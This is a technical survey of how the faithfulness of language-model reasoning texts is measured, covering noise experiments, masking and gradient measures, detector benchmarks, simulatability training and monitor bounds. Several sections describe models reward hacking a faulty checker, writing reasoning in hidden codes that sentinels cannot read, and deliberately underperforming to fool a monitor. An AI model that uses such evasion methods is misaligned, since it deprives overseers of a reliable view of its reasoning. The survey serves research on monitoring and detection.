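The researchers corrupted some of the two million training examples. Prompt noise replaces one of the two factors with a random number, and reasoning noise replaces their product in the written step. The final answer is always correct for the original problem. In 2 × 9 − 19 → 50 − 19 → 96, for example, reasoning noise has replaced 18 with 50. A model has to use the prompt to predict the answer, because the written step would give 31.

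They compare two definitions of faithfulness. The consistency-based one requires the model's step and answer to match the correct ones for every prompt. Transcripts are enough to check this, but not to tell whether the model reads its step or ignores it. A chain with a wrong step also fails this definition, even when the answer follows from that step.

The intervention-based definition covers every combination of prompt and step, including steps that conflict with the prompt. In perfect **stepwise reasoning**, the model always answers according to the written step, while in perfect **skip-step reasoning**, it always answers according to the prompt. For example, if the prompt is 2 × 9 − 19 and the written step is 50 − 19, with arithmetic modulo 97, the stepwise model answers 31 and the skip-step model answers 96. A model counts as faithful if it reasons stepwise and also writes the correct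 step.

With no noise in the training data, a model could learn either method and make no errors, but the models learned to read the step. They still read it when there was a little reasoning noise, but increasingly ignored the step once that noise passed a threshold, which depended on the amount of prompt noise. The study's two main measures rose sharply at that threshold: the share of wrong steps that still led to a correct answer, and how often the model's top answer stayed the same after a random change to the step.

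Wang and colleagues attribute the initial preference to simplicity. Answering from the step takes one operation (18 − 19), whereas answering from the prompt takes two. They tested this with longer prompts of the form (a + b) × c − d, which made answering from the prompt harder, and the models then tolerated more noise in the reasoning before they began to skip it. The models still preferred the simpler expression when the prompt and the step swapped positions, so position doesn't explain the result.

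The method also changed during training. With 1% prompt noise and 10% reasoning noise, a model first learned the format, then stepwise reasoning, then a mixed mode, and finally skip-step reasoning. This order makes sense because the reasoning step is easier to use than the prompt but gives the right answer only about 90% of the time, compared with 99% for the prompt, so continued training favours using the prompt. When the prompt was at least as noisy as the step, the models did not reach skip-step reasoning.

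In the mixed mode, the model answered confidently if the prompt and the step agreed. If they conflicted, it spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers. Wang and colleagues see this as an early form of self-checking, but the model seems to have learned to detect a conflict without learning to resolve it. With 10% noise in both places, an ideal predictor would instead give about 47% to each of the two candidate answers.

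The study gives a clear mechanism by which a model can stop using its transcripts while still writing them flawlessly. But its models had three layers and a vocabulary of about 100 tokens, and they learned only by imitating examples. Large models now also learn by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Jia and colleagues provide some evidence about this kind of training. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time, then changed the hint's value in either the prompt or the reasoning text. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the effect of changing the prompt grew relative to the effect of changing the reasoning. Their modified training methods, which a later section covers, reduced this shift.

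### Entropy, masking and gradients

Editing texts by hand requires a new test for each task. Jia and colleagues wanted measures that work on any task, and propose these:

| Property | What they compute | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | H_q(A \| R), the answer's entropy under a separate reference model q | Lower |
| Completeness | D(p(A \| Q, R) ‖ p(A \| R)), the change when the answer can't draw on the question | Lower |
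| Completeness | The question's share of the gradient | Lower |
| Necessity | D(p(A \| Q, R) ‖ p(A \| Q)), the change when the answer can't draw on the text | Higher |
| Necessity | The reasoning text's share of the gradient | Higher |

The reference model is meant to avoid circularity, since the model that wrote a text might predict its own answer from cues that are meaningless to other readers.

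For the KL measures, the researchers mask attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. With the question masked, the answer tokens can attend to the reasoning but not directly to the question. This is weaker than deleting the question, because the model computed its internal values for the reasoning tokens while those tokens could still attend to the question. Those values may carry information that the words do not, so a hint could still reach the answer through them.

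The gradient measures use small changes instead of removal. Inside the model, a vector called an embedding represents each token. For token t, the gradient g_t is how fast the loss on the answer changes as one nudges that vector. The text's share is

Σ g_t over the reasoning text / Σ g_t over the question, the reasoning text and the answer

Because these are sums, adding tokens to the text can increase its share. Suppose a question has 200 tokens with a gradient of 3 each, and the text has 200 tokens with a gradient of 1 each. Ignoring the answer tokens, the text's share is 25%. If the text had 5,000 such tokens, its share would be 89%, although no single token matters more than before. An embedding also can't really change by a tiny amount, since a token is either one word or another. Jia and colleagues accept that gradients show only local sensitivity and describe all their measures as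 diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

The measures were validated on two models that were given hints on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using only the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four recent language models judged whether the reasoning text acknowledged the hint's influence. They found that it did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The entropy and gradient measures also rated Qwen3-8B as more faithful. The KL measure of necessity separated the models just as clearly but ranked them in the wrong order.

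This is limited support for the measures that ranked the two models correctly, because a meaningless measure would have an even chance of doing the same. The two gradient shares are also not independent evidence, because when one rises the other usually falls. Acknowledging a hint doesn't show that a model used its written reasoning, since it could mention the professor's guess there and still take the answer directly from the prompt.

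### Why KL misleads when answers are nearly certain

After training, models are often almost certain of their answers, and KL divergence then depends heavily on very small probabilities. Suppose there are two possible answers:

| Probability of the model's answer | Probability after masking | KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 6.89 |
| 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |
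| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.007 |

Masking switches the model's preferred answer in each of the first four rows, but the divergence varies by a factor of about 170. It triples between the second and fourth rows only because the model is more confident both before and after masking. A difference in divergence between two models, or between two stages of training, can therefore reflect a difference in confidence rather than in how much the model uses the text.

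Jia and colleagues observed this problem in a model they had trained to repair code. Its KL measure of completeness depended strongly on the entropy of the answer, but did not simply rise or fall with it. The gradient share varied much more smoothly, probably because for a single-token answer with two options, every gradient contains the same factor, 1 − p, where p is the answer's probability. Dividing by the total cancels this factor.

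They attribute the wrong ranking on GPQA to an unspecified bias and do not claim that near-certainty caused it. The hints may also have contributed. Masking the reasoning text leaves the hint visible in the question, so a model can often give the hinted answer without the text. The divergence is then small even if the hint's influence normally passes through the text. This would be the same ambiguity as with the model that can multiply internally but copies from its text when the text is available.

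A variant of the measure uses the reference model on both sides of the comparison, which helps when the weights of the model under study are not public. But this variant measures how much the reference model needs the text. If the reference model can solve the problem without the text, the value stays small even when the model under study relied on every line.

### What an edited text can and cannot show

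Directly editing the text avoids some of these problems, but the result can still have several explanations. Suppose a researcher cuts the reasoning for 17 × 24 after its first step, changes that step to 17 × 20 = 350, and lets the model continue:

| What the model does | Answer | Usual reading of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the written step | 418 | Uses its text |
| Ignores the text and computes from the question | 408 | Does not use its text |
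| Reads the step, notices the error and corrects it | 408 | Does not use its text |
| Detects a conflict and guesses | Almost any number | Uses its text |

The test can't distinguish the third model, which reads its text closely, from the second, which doesn't read it at all. Models trained to check their work may be especially likely to repair an error, so an edit test could rate them as less faithful because they reason more carefully.

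The fourth case resembles the mixed mode in Wang and colleagues' experiment. A model that wrote 350 itself might have carried on to 418. But when 350 appears in a text the model would almost never have written, the input is unusual, and the model may behave differently than it does on its own texts. The edit has a causal effect on the answer, but that effect doesn't show that the model normally derives its answer from the steps.

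It therefore helps to record the new answer, as well as whether the answer changed. An answer of 418 is good evidence that the model followed the edited step, because little else would produce that number. Wang and colleagues' definition of stepwise reasoning requires the new answer to follow from the edited step, but their simpler measure is only the share of answers that stay the same.

That simpler measure is misleading in their experiment on shortcuts. The problems have the form (a − b) × c → d × c, modulo 38, and the researchers selected cases where c is 0, 2 or 19 because the model can often guess the answer from c alone. They then replaced d with a random value. But if c is 0, the answer is 0 for every d, so even a model that reasoned perfectly step by step would keep its answer. If c is 19, it would keep its answer half the time. Averaged over the three values of c, it would keep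 its answer in about 52% of cases and appear to ignore its written reasoning. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the measure was higher or lower on these problems, so the experiment gives little evidence about shortcuts.

Researchers can avoid giving the model unusual input by replacing a step with one the model might naturally have written, as Yu and colleagues do. But such a replacement usually leads back to the same answer, and the model would almost never have written a step that clearly implies a different answer.

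### Detectors against labelled cases

An average over many texts can show that a model often ignores its reasoning, but a reader usually wants to know whether a particular text is faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven methods for deciding this, including two simple baselines. The study collected over 1,000 reasoning texts from four language models on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts labelled each text as faithful or unfaithful.

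These are some results for two of the models. The F1 score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of flagged texts that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful texts that the method flags.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, logic | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | Gemini 2.5 Flash, logic | Gemini 2.5 Flash, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.4 | 37.4 | 25.0 | 13.6 |
| Insert mistakes | 47.9 | 66.7 | 37.5 | 40.0 |
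| Remove steps | 27.6 | 46.2 | 31.7 | 15.4 |
| Make the model answer early | 48.6 | 53.3 | 43.8 | 30.3 |
| Track the answer's probability | 45.9 | 30.8 | – | – |
| Information gain | 51.2 | 20.2 | – | – |
| A language model judges the whole text | 77.7 | 67.8 | 54.7 | 41.6 |

The edit tests flag a text as unfaithful if the answer stays the same after the edit. Inserting mistakes worked best in mathematics, where each step tends to depend on the one before. Shen and colleagues conclude that such tests are informative only when they change a step that causally affects the answer. In texts with redundant or loosely connected steps, an edit often changes a step the answer never depended on.

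The low scores for information gain have a simpler explanation. The paper defines information gain as H(R) − H(R | Q), which is how much knowing the question reduces uncertainty about the text. The formula doesn't include the answer, so it can't measure whether the text influenced the answer.

Language models that judged the text did best in most cases. On biology questions answered by Gemini, however, removing steps scored 66.7, while the judge of the whole text scored 42.5. The judges did worse on texts from the two stronger models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, than on texts from the two smaller ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincing unfaithful texts.

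The labels limit what these results can show, because the experts saw the question, the text and the answer, but no model internals or intervention results. They looked for signs such as skipped steps, the most common sign overall, or a one-sided defence of the chosen option. In one case, a model argued that the Irish are an ethnic group who love dancing, and the stated reason for the label is "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning". Such signs may well correlate with unfaithfulness, but a model can leave a step out of its text and still depend on everything it did write. It can also write a fluent text with no gaps and use none of it, as the second model in the multiplication example does.

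The comparison therefore favours the judges. Like the experts, they read a text and looked for suspicious patterns, and the judging instructions published with the benchmark describe the same two kinds of fault that the experts used. Edit tests measure something else, so when they disagree with the labels, either could be wrong. The agreement between the two experts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement) doesn't settle which is wrong, because it was calculated after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve.

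The benchmark is more useful for separating faithfulness from correctness. The experts labelled 23% of the texts with correct answers as unfaithful, and 52% of those with wrong answers. The two properties are related, but a correct answer is weak evidence of faithfulness, even as judged by a careful reader.

### If the task requires the reasoning

Scott Emmons and colleagues, in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), argue that many demonstrations of unfaithfulness use tasks for which the model didn't need to write out its reasoning. They distinguish reasoning as rationalization, which accompanies an answer the model could have given anyway, from reasoning as computation, which the model needs to reach the answer. A model can easily leave a hint out of a rationalization, but it would have difficulty omitting a calculation it can't do without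 writing.

To test this, researchers made the undesirable behaviour in earlier set-ups harder, so that the model had to reason in writing to carry it out. The text then revealed what the model was doing. Models could learn to hide their intentions, but only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimization against the program monitoring the text.

Barez and colleagues argue that chain of thought does not amount to explanation and is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They require an explanation to be a correct causal abstraction, and a text may be useful to the model without being one.

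The two positions are mostly compatible. Suppose a model must choose between two suppliers and can't add up their costs without writing. A note in the prompt favours one supplier, and the model leaves the other's discount out of its calculation without mentioning the note. The written sums are necessary, because the model would have chosen differently with different totals. A reader who checks them may notice the missing discount, but can't tell from the text why the model left it out. Emmons and colleagues could reasonably count this as a success for monitoring, and Barez and colleagues could count it as a failure of explanation.

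They differ more on how much weight the hint experiments should carry. A multiple-choice question that a model could answer immediately is a poor test if the concern is a dangerous task that the model can't complete without extended reasoning. But the experiments are directly relevant to whether a doctor or a judge can rely on the model's stated reasons for a recommendation, because the model may need little reasoning to make it.

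The argument from necessity also has limits. A model may need to write something, but not in a form that people can follow, so hidden encoding remains possible. Additional tokens may also help the model by allowing more computation, whatever the words are. Newer models may need written reasoning for fewer tasks, so anyone who relies on this argument has to test each new model with its reasoning removed.

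## What an outside reader can predict from the reasoning

To judge how well a model's reasoning text guides a reader to its behaviour, an evaluator has to have an outside reader make predictions from the text and then check them against what the model does. Showing that the model uses the text is not enough, because a reader can learn nothing from text the model depends on in every line, and may still learn how the model behaves from text it never uses.

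### Predicting answers to related questions

A text that only states the answer easily passes the forward simulation test that Jacovi and Goldberg describe. **Counterfactual simulatability** avoids this problem by asking about a different question. Let Q′ be a question related to Q, and let A′ be the model's answer to it. A reader h predicts A′ with and without the reasoning text, and the measure is the gain in accuracy:

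gain = P[h(Q, R, A, Q′) = A′] − P[h(Q, A, Q′) = A′]

The reader sees the original answer A both times, so a text that only repeats it earns nothing.

Suppose a shop uses a model to decide which orders get free delivery. A member orders £60 of goods, and the model answers yes. A reader can think of two equally likely rules: free delivery for orders over £50, or free delivery for members. The related questions are a member's order for £20 and a non-member's order for £80. The model goes by the value of the order, so it answers no to the first and yes to the second.

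| Reasoning text | Determines the original answer? | Accuracy on the related questions | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delivery is free" | Yes | 50% | 0 |
| "The order is over £50, so delivery is free" | Yes | 100% | 50 |
| "The customer is a member, so delivery is free" | Yes | 0% | −50 |

The first text determines the original answer, but a reader can't use it to predict any other. The third is a valid-looking derivation, but anyone who believes it will wrongly predict the answers to both related questions. Sufficiency doesn't distinguish these texts, because each determines the original answer.

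The gain depends on the choice of related questions. For a non-member's £20 order, both rules give the answer "no", so the reader predicts correctly without any text and all three texts have a gain of 0.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) also lets the reader decline to predict. A new input is "unsimulatable" if a person can't infer the model's answer to it. A good explanation must be general enough to cover inputs the reader hasn't seen and precise enough that the reader's predictions match the model's behaviour. The bare answer in the example isn't general, and the text about membership is general but imprecise.

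The idea is older than chain of thought. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) credit it to a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal evaluated explanations by whether they helped people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. Another 2020 paper automated the test and adjusted it for explanations that leak the answer.

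Recent studies measure a reader's accuracy in two phases, as the formula requires, first without the explanation and then with it. The first phase is needed because readers can often guess a model's answer from their own knowledge, so measuring accuracy only with the explanation would overstate how much the explanation helps. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) keeps the context the same, changes only the question about it, and shows the reader the model's original answer in both phases. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as readers. It creates the related questions through controlled edits and compares this method with others.

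### Rewarding texts that make the model predictable

Hase and Potts turn the test into a training method called counterfactual simulation training. In its main version, Q contains a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and Q′ is the same prompt without the hint. Every question has two options, so if the text shows that the hint changed the answer, the reader knows that the model would have chosen the other option without it.

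A second language model, the simulator, reads the text and predicts A′. If the prediction is wrong, the model under training rewrites its text to state the hint's influence, making up to ten attempts until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes texts that led to correct predictions more probable and the others less probable. The cycle repeats for up to six rounds. The method only rewards texts that let the simulator determine whether a hint mattered, and doesn't discourage the model from following hints.

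Accuracy would be misleading here. If hints change 16% of answers, a monitor that never reports influence is right 84% of the time. Hase and Potts therefore use the G-mean, √(recall × specificity), which is 0 for such a monitor. Recall is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it does not flag.

On four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law, the method raised the G-mean of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points. A simulator that saw only the answers hardly improved, so the gain came from the texts. On the logic questions, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Those figures imply a G-mean gain of about 57 points, more than the reported maximum of 48, so they may come from a different calculation.

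In one example, a user ate the last doughnut, which her husband was saving, and asks whether that was wrong. The prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model wrote that the offence was minor and answered no. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge this unacceptable and that it would answer yes, but that it would adjust its answer to the user's view. Hase and Potts write that the text from before training doesn't mention the user's opinion. It does in the transcript they print, but the model didn't acknowledge there that the opinion changed its answer. A check that only looks for mentions of the user's opinion would have passed both texts.

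The method worked much less well on more general questions. For these, a language model wrote variations on the original, for example by asking about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least". The researchers kept variations on which the simulator and the model disagreed about the correct answer, so the simulator couldn't succeed just by answering the question itself. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b:

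| Questions | What changed |
|---|---|
| Logic | The text's contribution to the simulator's accuracy rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points |
| Ethics (justice) | The text's contribution rose from 1.5 to 3 points |
| Ethics (commonsense) and law | The simulator improved, but because the model's answers became more consistent |
| General knowledge | No improvement |

Even after training, reading the text improved predictions by at most 3 points. The difference from the first version makes sense, because a single sentence can reveal what removing one hint would do, while predicting answers to varied questions requires some understanding of how the model generally decides. The benefit also didn't transfer between the two kinds of question.

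The training generalized to kinds of hints the model had not seen, except for hints against an option. In an experiment with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one.

Rewriting the texts worked better than reinforcement learning with the same reward. It reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours instead of more than ten. On new kinds of hint it reached 81%, compared with about 67% for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning lengthened the texts from 137 words to 187, while rewriting shortened them slightly to 133, so a text can disclose a hint without becoming longer.

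These results show that a model can learn to report one kind of influence accurately. They don't show that the new sentences affect the answer, but an accurate report helps a reader predict the model's behaviour even if deleting it would leave the answer the same.

### The most that a monitor can gain

A monitor usually has a narrower task than predicting answers to new questions. It has to predict some property Y of the output, such as whether a program contains hard-coded answers to its tests. Anwar and colleagues assume that Y depends only on the question and the answer, apart from chance. Their ideal monitor knows all the relevant probabilities but doesn't see the answer. Its gain, δ, is its accuracy with the question and the text minus its accuracy with the question alone, and they prove that

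0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; R | Q))

with the information in nats. The proof has four steps:

1. The ideal monitor always chooses the most probable value of Y. It is right with probability max p(y | Q, R) if it has the text and max p(y | Q) if it doesn't.
2. The difference between these two maxima is at most the sum of |p(y | Q, R) − p(y | Q)| over all values y.
3. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, that sum is at most √(2D), where D is the KL divergence between the two distributions.
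4. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, and the average of D is I(Y; R | Q).

The gain can't be negative because an ideal monitor can ignore the text.

Suppose a model cheats in half of its runs, and a monitor that reads the text judges correctly 90% of the time whether it cheated. The probabilities are the same as for the witness's note about the coin, so the text carries 0.531 bits, or 0.368 nats. The bound on the gain in accuracy is √(2 × 0.368) = 0.86, or 86 points, while the actual gain is 40 points, from 50% to 90%.

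Step 2 gives a looser bound than necessary. Probabilities add up to 1, so a change in one outcome's probability must be offset by changes in the others. The difference for any single outcome is therefore at most half the sum of the absolute differences. This halves the bound to 43 points, close to the actual gain.

Reading the reasoning may not make predictions more accurate, even when I(Y; R | Q) is positive. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of runs. Its reasoning looks suspicious in 20% of runs, and it goes on to cheat in 40% of those, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The reasoning carries 0.14 bits of information about cheating, but "no cheating" is the best guess whether or not the reasoning looks suspicious, so a monitor is right 90% of the time with or without it. But a reviewer who inspected only the suspicious runs would catch 80% of the cheating. When misconduct is rare, accuracy can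 therefore greatly understate how useful the reasoning is.

Anwar and colleagues also show how Y relates to the answer as a whole:

I(A; R | Q) = I(Y; R | Q) + I(A; R | Q, Y)

This follows from expanding I(A, Y; R | Q) in both orders. One of the four resulting terms, I(Y; R | Q, A), is zero because the text adds no information about Y beyond the question and the answer. If the text improves the monitor's accuracy, the bound requires I(Y; R | Q) to be positive, so I(A; R | Q) must also be positive.

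It is not sufficient, because all the information may be in the last term. Suppose a model writing a program makes two independent choices, each between equally likely options: whether to use a loop or recursion, and whether to solve the problem or hard-code the test answers. If the reasoning reveals only the first choice, I(A; R | Q) is 1 bit, but none of that information helps a monitor detect cheating.

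The result partly supports the argument of Emmons and colleagues that reasoning is easier to monitor when the task requires it. According to Anwar and colleagues, I(A; R | Q) must be positive if a model needs its reasoning text, a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring. This implication holds only if the text varies between runs. Otherwise I(A; R | Q) is 0, as in the XOR example.

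The proof of the bound works for any variable Y. If A′ replaces Y and the reader already has Q, A and Q′, the same formula limits an ideal reader's gain in counterfactual simulatability. But the ideal reader knows the model's exact probabilities, so it would need no explanation to know how the shop's model treats members. A reader who knows the model less well can gain more than the bound, because they also learn things from the text that the ideal reader already knows.

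### Two sources of error in a real monitor

A real monitor has to estimate two things: what answer will follow the text, and whether that answer has the property. Write q(A | Q, R) for its estimate of the answer and v(Y | Q, A) for its judgment of the property, where the true rule is g(Y | Q, A). Anwar and colleagues prove that the accuracy it loses relative to the ideal monitor is at most √(2ε), where

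ε ≤ E[D(p(A | Q, R) ‖ q(A | Q, R))] + E[D(g(Y | Q, A) ‖ v(Y | Q, A))]

The first term is the **information gap** and the second is the **elicitation error**. In the proof, the joint divergence for A and Y equals the sum of the two terms, and discarding A cannot increase the divergence.

Suppose a model writes "same approach as last time" and then hard-codes the test answers. A monitor that has no record of the earlier approach has an information gap. Another monitor may correctly predict a program that returns 42 for the first test but fail to classify this as cheating, which is an elicitation error. Examples of the model's reasoning and answers help with an information gap, while a more capable monitor or clearer instructions help with an elicitation error.

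The bound is loose in practice. An information gap of 0.02 nats and an elicitation error of 0.06 add up to 0.08, which allows a loss of √(2 × 0.08) = 0.4, or 40 points.

Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for current models, which have little ability to hide reasoning in a code. One of their experiments seems to be evidence against this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on difficult mathematics problems with a faulty checker that accepted any negative number. By the end of training, 99% of the model's answers exploited the fault, and a monitor built on the same original model was right only 32% of the time. The texts looked like genuine attempts, with correct intermediate steps, before the model gave a negative number. A monitor that predicts the honest answer from such a text has the wrong q, which is an information gap by the paper's definition, even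 though the text contains no code.

The experiment also shows why a monitor's accuracy should be compared with a baseline. On programming problems, a monitor was right 92% of the time after similar training, but the model was cheating in 96% of runs, so always guessing "cheating" would have been slightly more accurate.

In theory, having the model under study predict its own answers removes the information gap, since q then equals p. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that a model trained to write obscure reasoning was its own best monitor. The gap is guaranteed to disappear only if the model predicts its answers as accurately as it produces them, which a model trying to avoid detection might not do when asked.

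The theory covers only properties of the output. The assumption that Y depends only on Q and A may fail if a monitor checks for a property of the model itself, such as whether it detects that it is being tested.

### Comparing two readers of the same text

The information gap could become large if a model learned to write reasoning that it can use and others can't. Traditional definitions of such hidden encoding compare a text with a known distribution of texts that contain none. Nobody has that distribution for reasoning texts, because building it would require already knowing which ones are free of hidden encoding.

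Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, compare what different readers can do with the text instead. They first extend V-information, which scores predictions by their log-probabilities, to any measure of success. Let X be whatever the reader has besides the text, and let u(y, c) be the utility of response c when the truth is y. The best expected result for a family of readers V is

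U_V(Y | X) = sup E[u(Y, d[X])], over all d in V

**Generalised V-information** is the improvement that the text makes possible:

I_V(R → Y | X) = U_V(Y | X, R) − U_V(Y | X)

If u is the log-probability of the correct outcome, this is ordinary V-information. If u is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, this is a gain in accuracy. Counterfactual simulatability is the special case of that gain where the target is A′. Accuracy has a practical advantage because log-probabilities from different models are hard to compare.

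The **steganographic gap** applies this measure to two readers. The receiver, usually the model that wrote the reasoning text, can use any hidden content. The second reader, which the paper calls the sentinel, is a trusted model of comparable ability that lacks the code for reading that content. The gap is the receiver's gain from the text minus the sentinel's, and dividing it by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap.

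| Reader | Accuracy without the text | Accuracy with it | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 60% | 80% | 20 |
| Sentinel | 60% | 65% | 5 |

Here the gap is 20 − 5 = 15 points and the normalised gap is 15/20 = 0.75, so three-quarters of the receiver's gain from the text is unavailable to the sentinel.

The older definition is a special case. Suppose half of all texts carry a hidden message, the task is to identify them, and the receiver always succeeds. The receiver's accuracy is then 50 percentage points higher than guessing. The sentinel can gain at most 50 points times the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, which is 0 if they are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. The normalised gap is therefore 1 minus that distance. It is 1 when the message is perfectly hidden, meaning that no statistical test of the text alone could detect it.

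### Tests of the gap

Current models are not good at hidden encoding, so Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues created it artificially. In the simplest test, they made part of a text unreadable to the sentinel and gave the receiver the original. With the same model in both roles, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1 as the unreadable part grew. The measure responded as intended, though to a difference the researchers had created themselves.

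A more realistic test used models trained to reason in a private code. The normalised gap was 0.92 for a sentinel that had learned none of the code, 0.29 for one that had learned part of it, and about 0 when the receiver and the sentinel were the same model. In another experiment, the gap grew as the receiver was trained more on encoding. The receiver was a version of GPT-4.1, and sentinels based on GPT-4.1 extracted more from its texts than sentinels based on GPT-5. So a stronger model is not always the better sentinel, perhaps because models from the same family share tendencies that help them decode each other's texts.

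Giving the sentinel more tokens to reason about the text reduced the gap. For the same partly encoded texts, the gap was near zero when the readers had to predict the answer, but large when they had to detect remarks about being evaluated.

In one control experiment, a model's summaries of loan applications carried a signal that any capable reader could pick up. With the summaries, the receiver and the sentinel both predicted the loan decision with about 88% accuracy, so nothing was hidden from the sentinel. The normalised gap was still −1 because the sentinel was less accurate without the summaries and so gained about 22 points from them, while the receiver gained 11.

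The same effect could conceal a real difference. If a receiver improves from 70% to 90% and a weaker sentinel from 50% to 70%, both gain 20 points and the gap is 0, though the receiver may still be using something that the sentinel can't read. Reporting each reader's accuracy as well as the gap would therefore help.

The paper also examines a method that Anthropic has used, in which one model paraphrases the reasoning and researchers then train copies of a base model on the original and paraphrased texts. If the copies trained on paraphrases perform just as well, that suggests the originals contained no useful hidden code. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues planted six kinds of hidden signal and tried two paraphrasing instructions. Five of the six signals largely survived the milder instruction. The stronger one disrupted more of them but damaged the content of 16% of the texts. A paraphrase that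 preserves the meaning also preserves any signal that is part of the meaning. Because the signals were planted in one artificial setting, the results show that paraphrasing can fail but not how often it does.

### What the gap can miss

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues prove two limits for readers of matched ability, who do equally well with everything except the hidden content. The first is that a test can miss hidden content if it omits a fact that will be available later. The proof uses two bits that determine the answer only together, as in the XOR problem. If one bit is the hidden content and the test omits the other, neither reader gains anything from the hidden content, so the gap is zero. Once the missing bit is available, only the receiver can use the hidden content, not the sentinel. For instance, a model might combine hidden content with information from a website that it can reach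 only after deployment.

The second limit is that any finite list of tasks will miss some hidden content, which produces a gap of zero on every listed task but a positive gap on a task outside the list. Adding a task can only shrink the set of messages that go undetected, because hidden content goes undetected only if it is useless to the receiver for every task on the list. It makes sense to start with the tasks where hidden content would do the most harm.

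Without matched ability, a positive gap need not mean that anything is hidden. A sentinel that can't follow advanced mathematics will gain little from a proof that hides nothing. The paper treats such a result as correct evidence that the sentinel is unsuitable. This is consistent with its definition, but someone who sees only a normalised gap of 0.75 can't tell whether the text contains a code or the sentinel is too weak. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues recommend trying sentinels of different strengths, because a gap that persists with very capable ones is better evidence of hidden encoding. Even then, the gap doesn't show intent, since a model may have developed a shorthand that others don't understand.

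The gap is also hard to measure in practice, because the definition compares the best possible readers, while the experiments use prompted models, which may do worse than they could. The measured gap is too large if the sentinel underperforms and too small if the receiver does. A receiver that recognises the test could underperform on purpose, but it would have to match the sentinel's gain fairly closely, because ignoring its own reasoning altogether would look suspicious. The paper therefore suggests keeping the sentinel's identity secret or using several sentinels at once.

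## Rewards based on likelihood and mutual information

The measures so far judge texts that a model has already written. To train a model to write better ones, developers need a score for each text, and most of these criteria can't supply one. Take I(A; R | Q), which is what the text adds about the answer for someone who has the question. The model computes p(A | Q, R) directly for any one text, but the measure also requires

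p(A | Q) = Σ p(R | Q) p(A | Q, R)

where the sum runs over every text the model might write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of just 100 tokens. Sufficiency and completeness require p(A | R), which also involves an average over every question that could have led to the text, and nobody knows how probable each question is. Deleting the question and running the model again does give a probability for the answer. But an ordinary model has seldom seen such an input, so the result is only a guess at p(A | R).

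Developers therefore train on surrogates, many of which are lower bounds on the quantity of interest. The difference between the bound and the true quantity is the slack, and in each of these bounds it is a KL divergence:

| Bound | Quantity it can't exceed | Source of the slack |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence lower bound (ELBO) | log p(A\|Q) | Texts drawn from a distribution other than the posterior |
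| Barber–Agakov bound | I(R;A) | The predictor's errors |
| Group estimate | I(A;R\|Q) | K sampled texts in place of all texts |

If a bound rises during training, the true quantity may have risen, or the slack may have shrunk.

### The ELBO, with two possible texts

For any text R, Bayes' rule gives

log p(A | Q) = log p(A | Q, R) + log p(R | Q) − log p(R | Q, A)

The last probability is the posterior, which is how likely the model is to have written R given that the answer A followed. Averaging over texts from any distribution q, and adding and subtracting log q(R), gives

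log p(A | Q) = E_q[log p(A | Q, R)] − D(q ‖ p(R | Q)) + D(q ‖ p(R | Q, A))

The final term can't be negative, so leaving it out gives a lower bound, the ELBO. The omitted term is the gap between the ELBO and the exact value.

Suppose a model writes one of two texts for 17 × 24. In 20% of runs it writes out the steps, and then answers 408 with probability 0.9. In the other 80% it writes "let me estimate", and then answers 408 with probability 0.1. The probability of 408 is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and ln 0.26 = −1.347. Of the runs that end in 408, the steps account for 0.18/0.26, or 69%. The bound depends on how often q picks the steps (figures in nats, rounded):

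| Share of steps under q | E_q[log p(A\|Q,R)] | D(q ‖ p(R\|Q)) | Bound | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as the model writes | −1.863 | 0 | −1.863 | 0.516 |
| 50% | −1.204 | 0.223 | −1.427 | 0.080 |
| 69%, the posterior | −0.781 | 0.566 | −1.347 | 0 |
| 100% | −0.105 | 1.609 | −1.715 | 0.368 |

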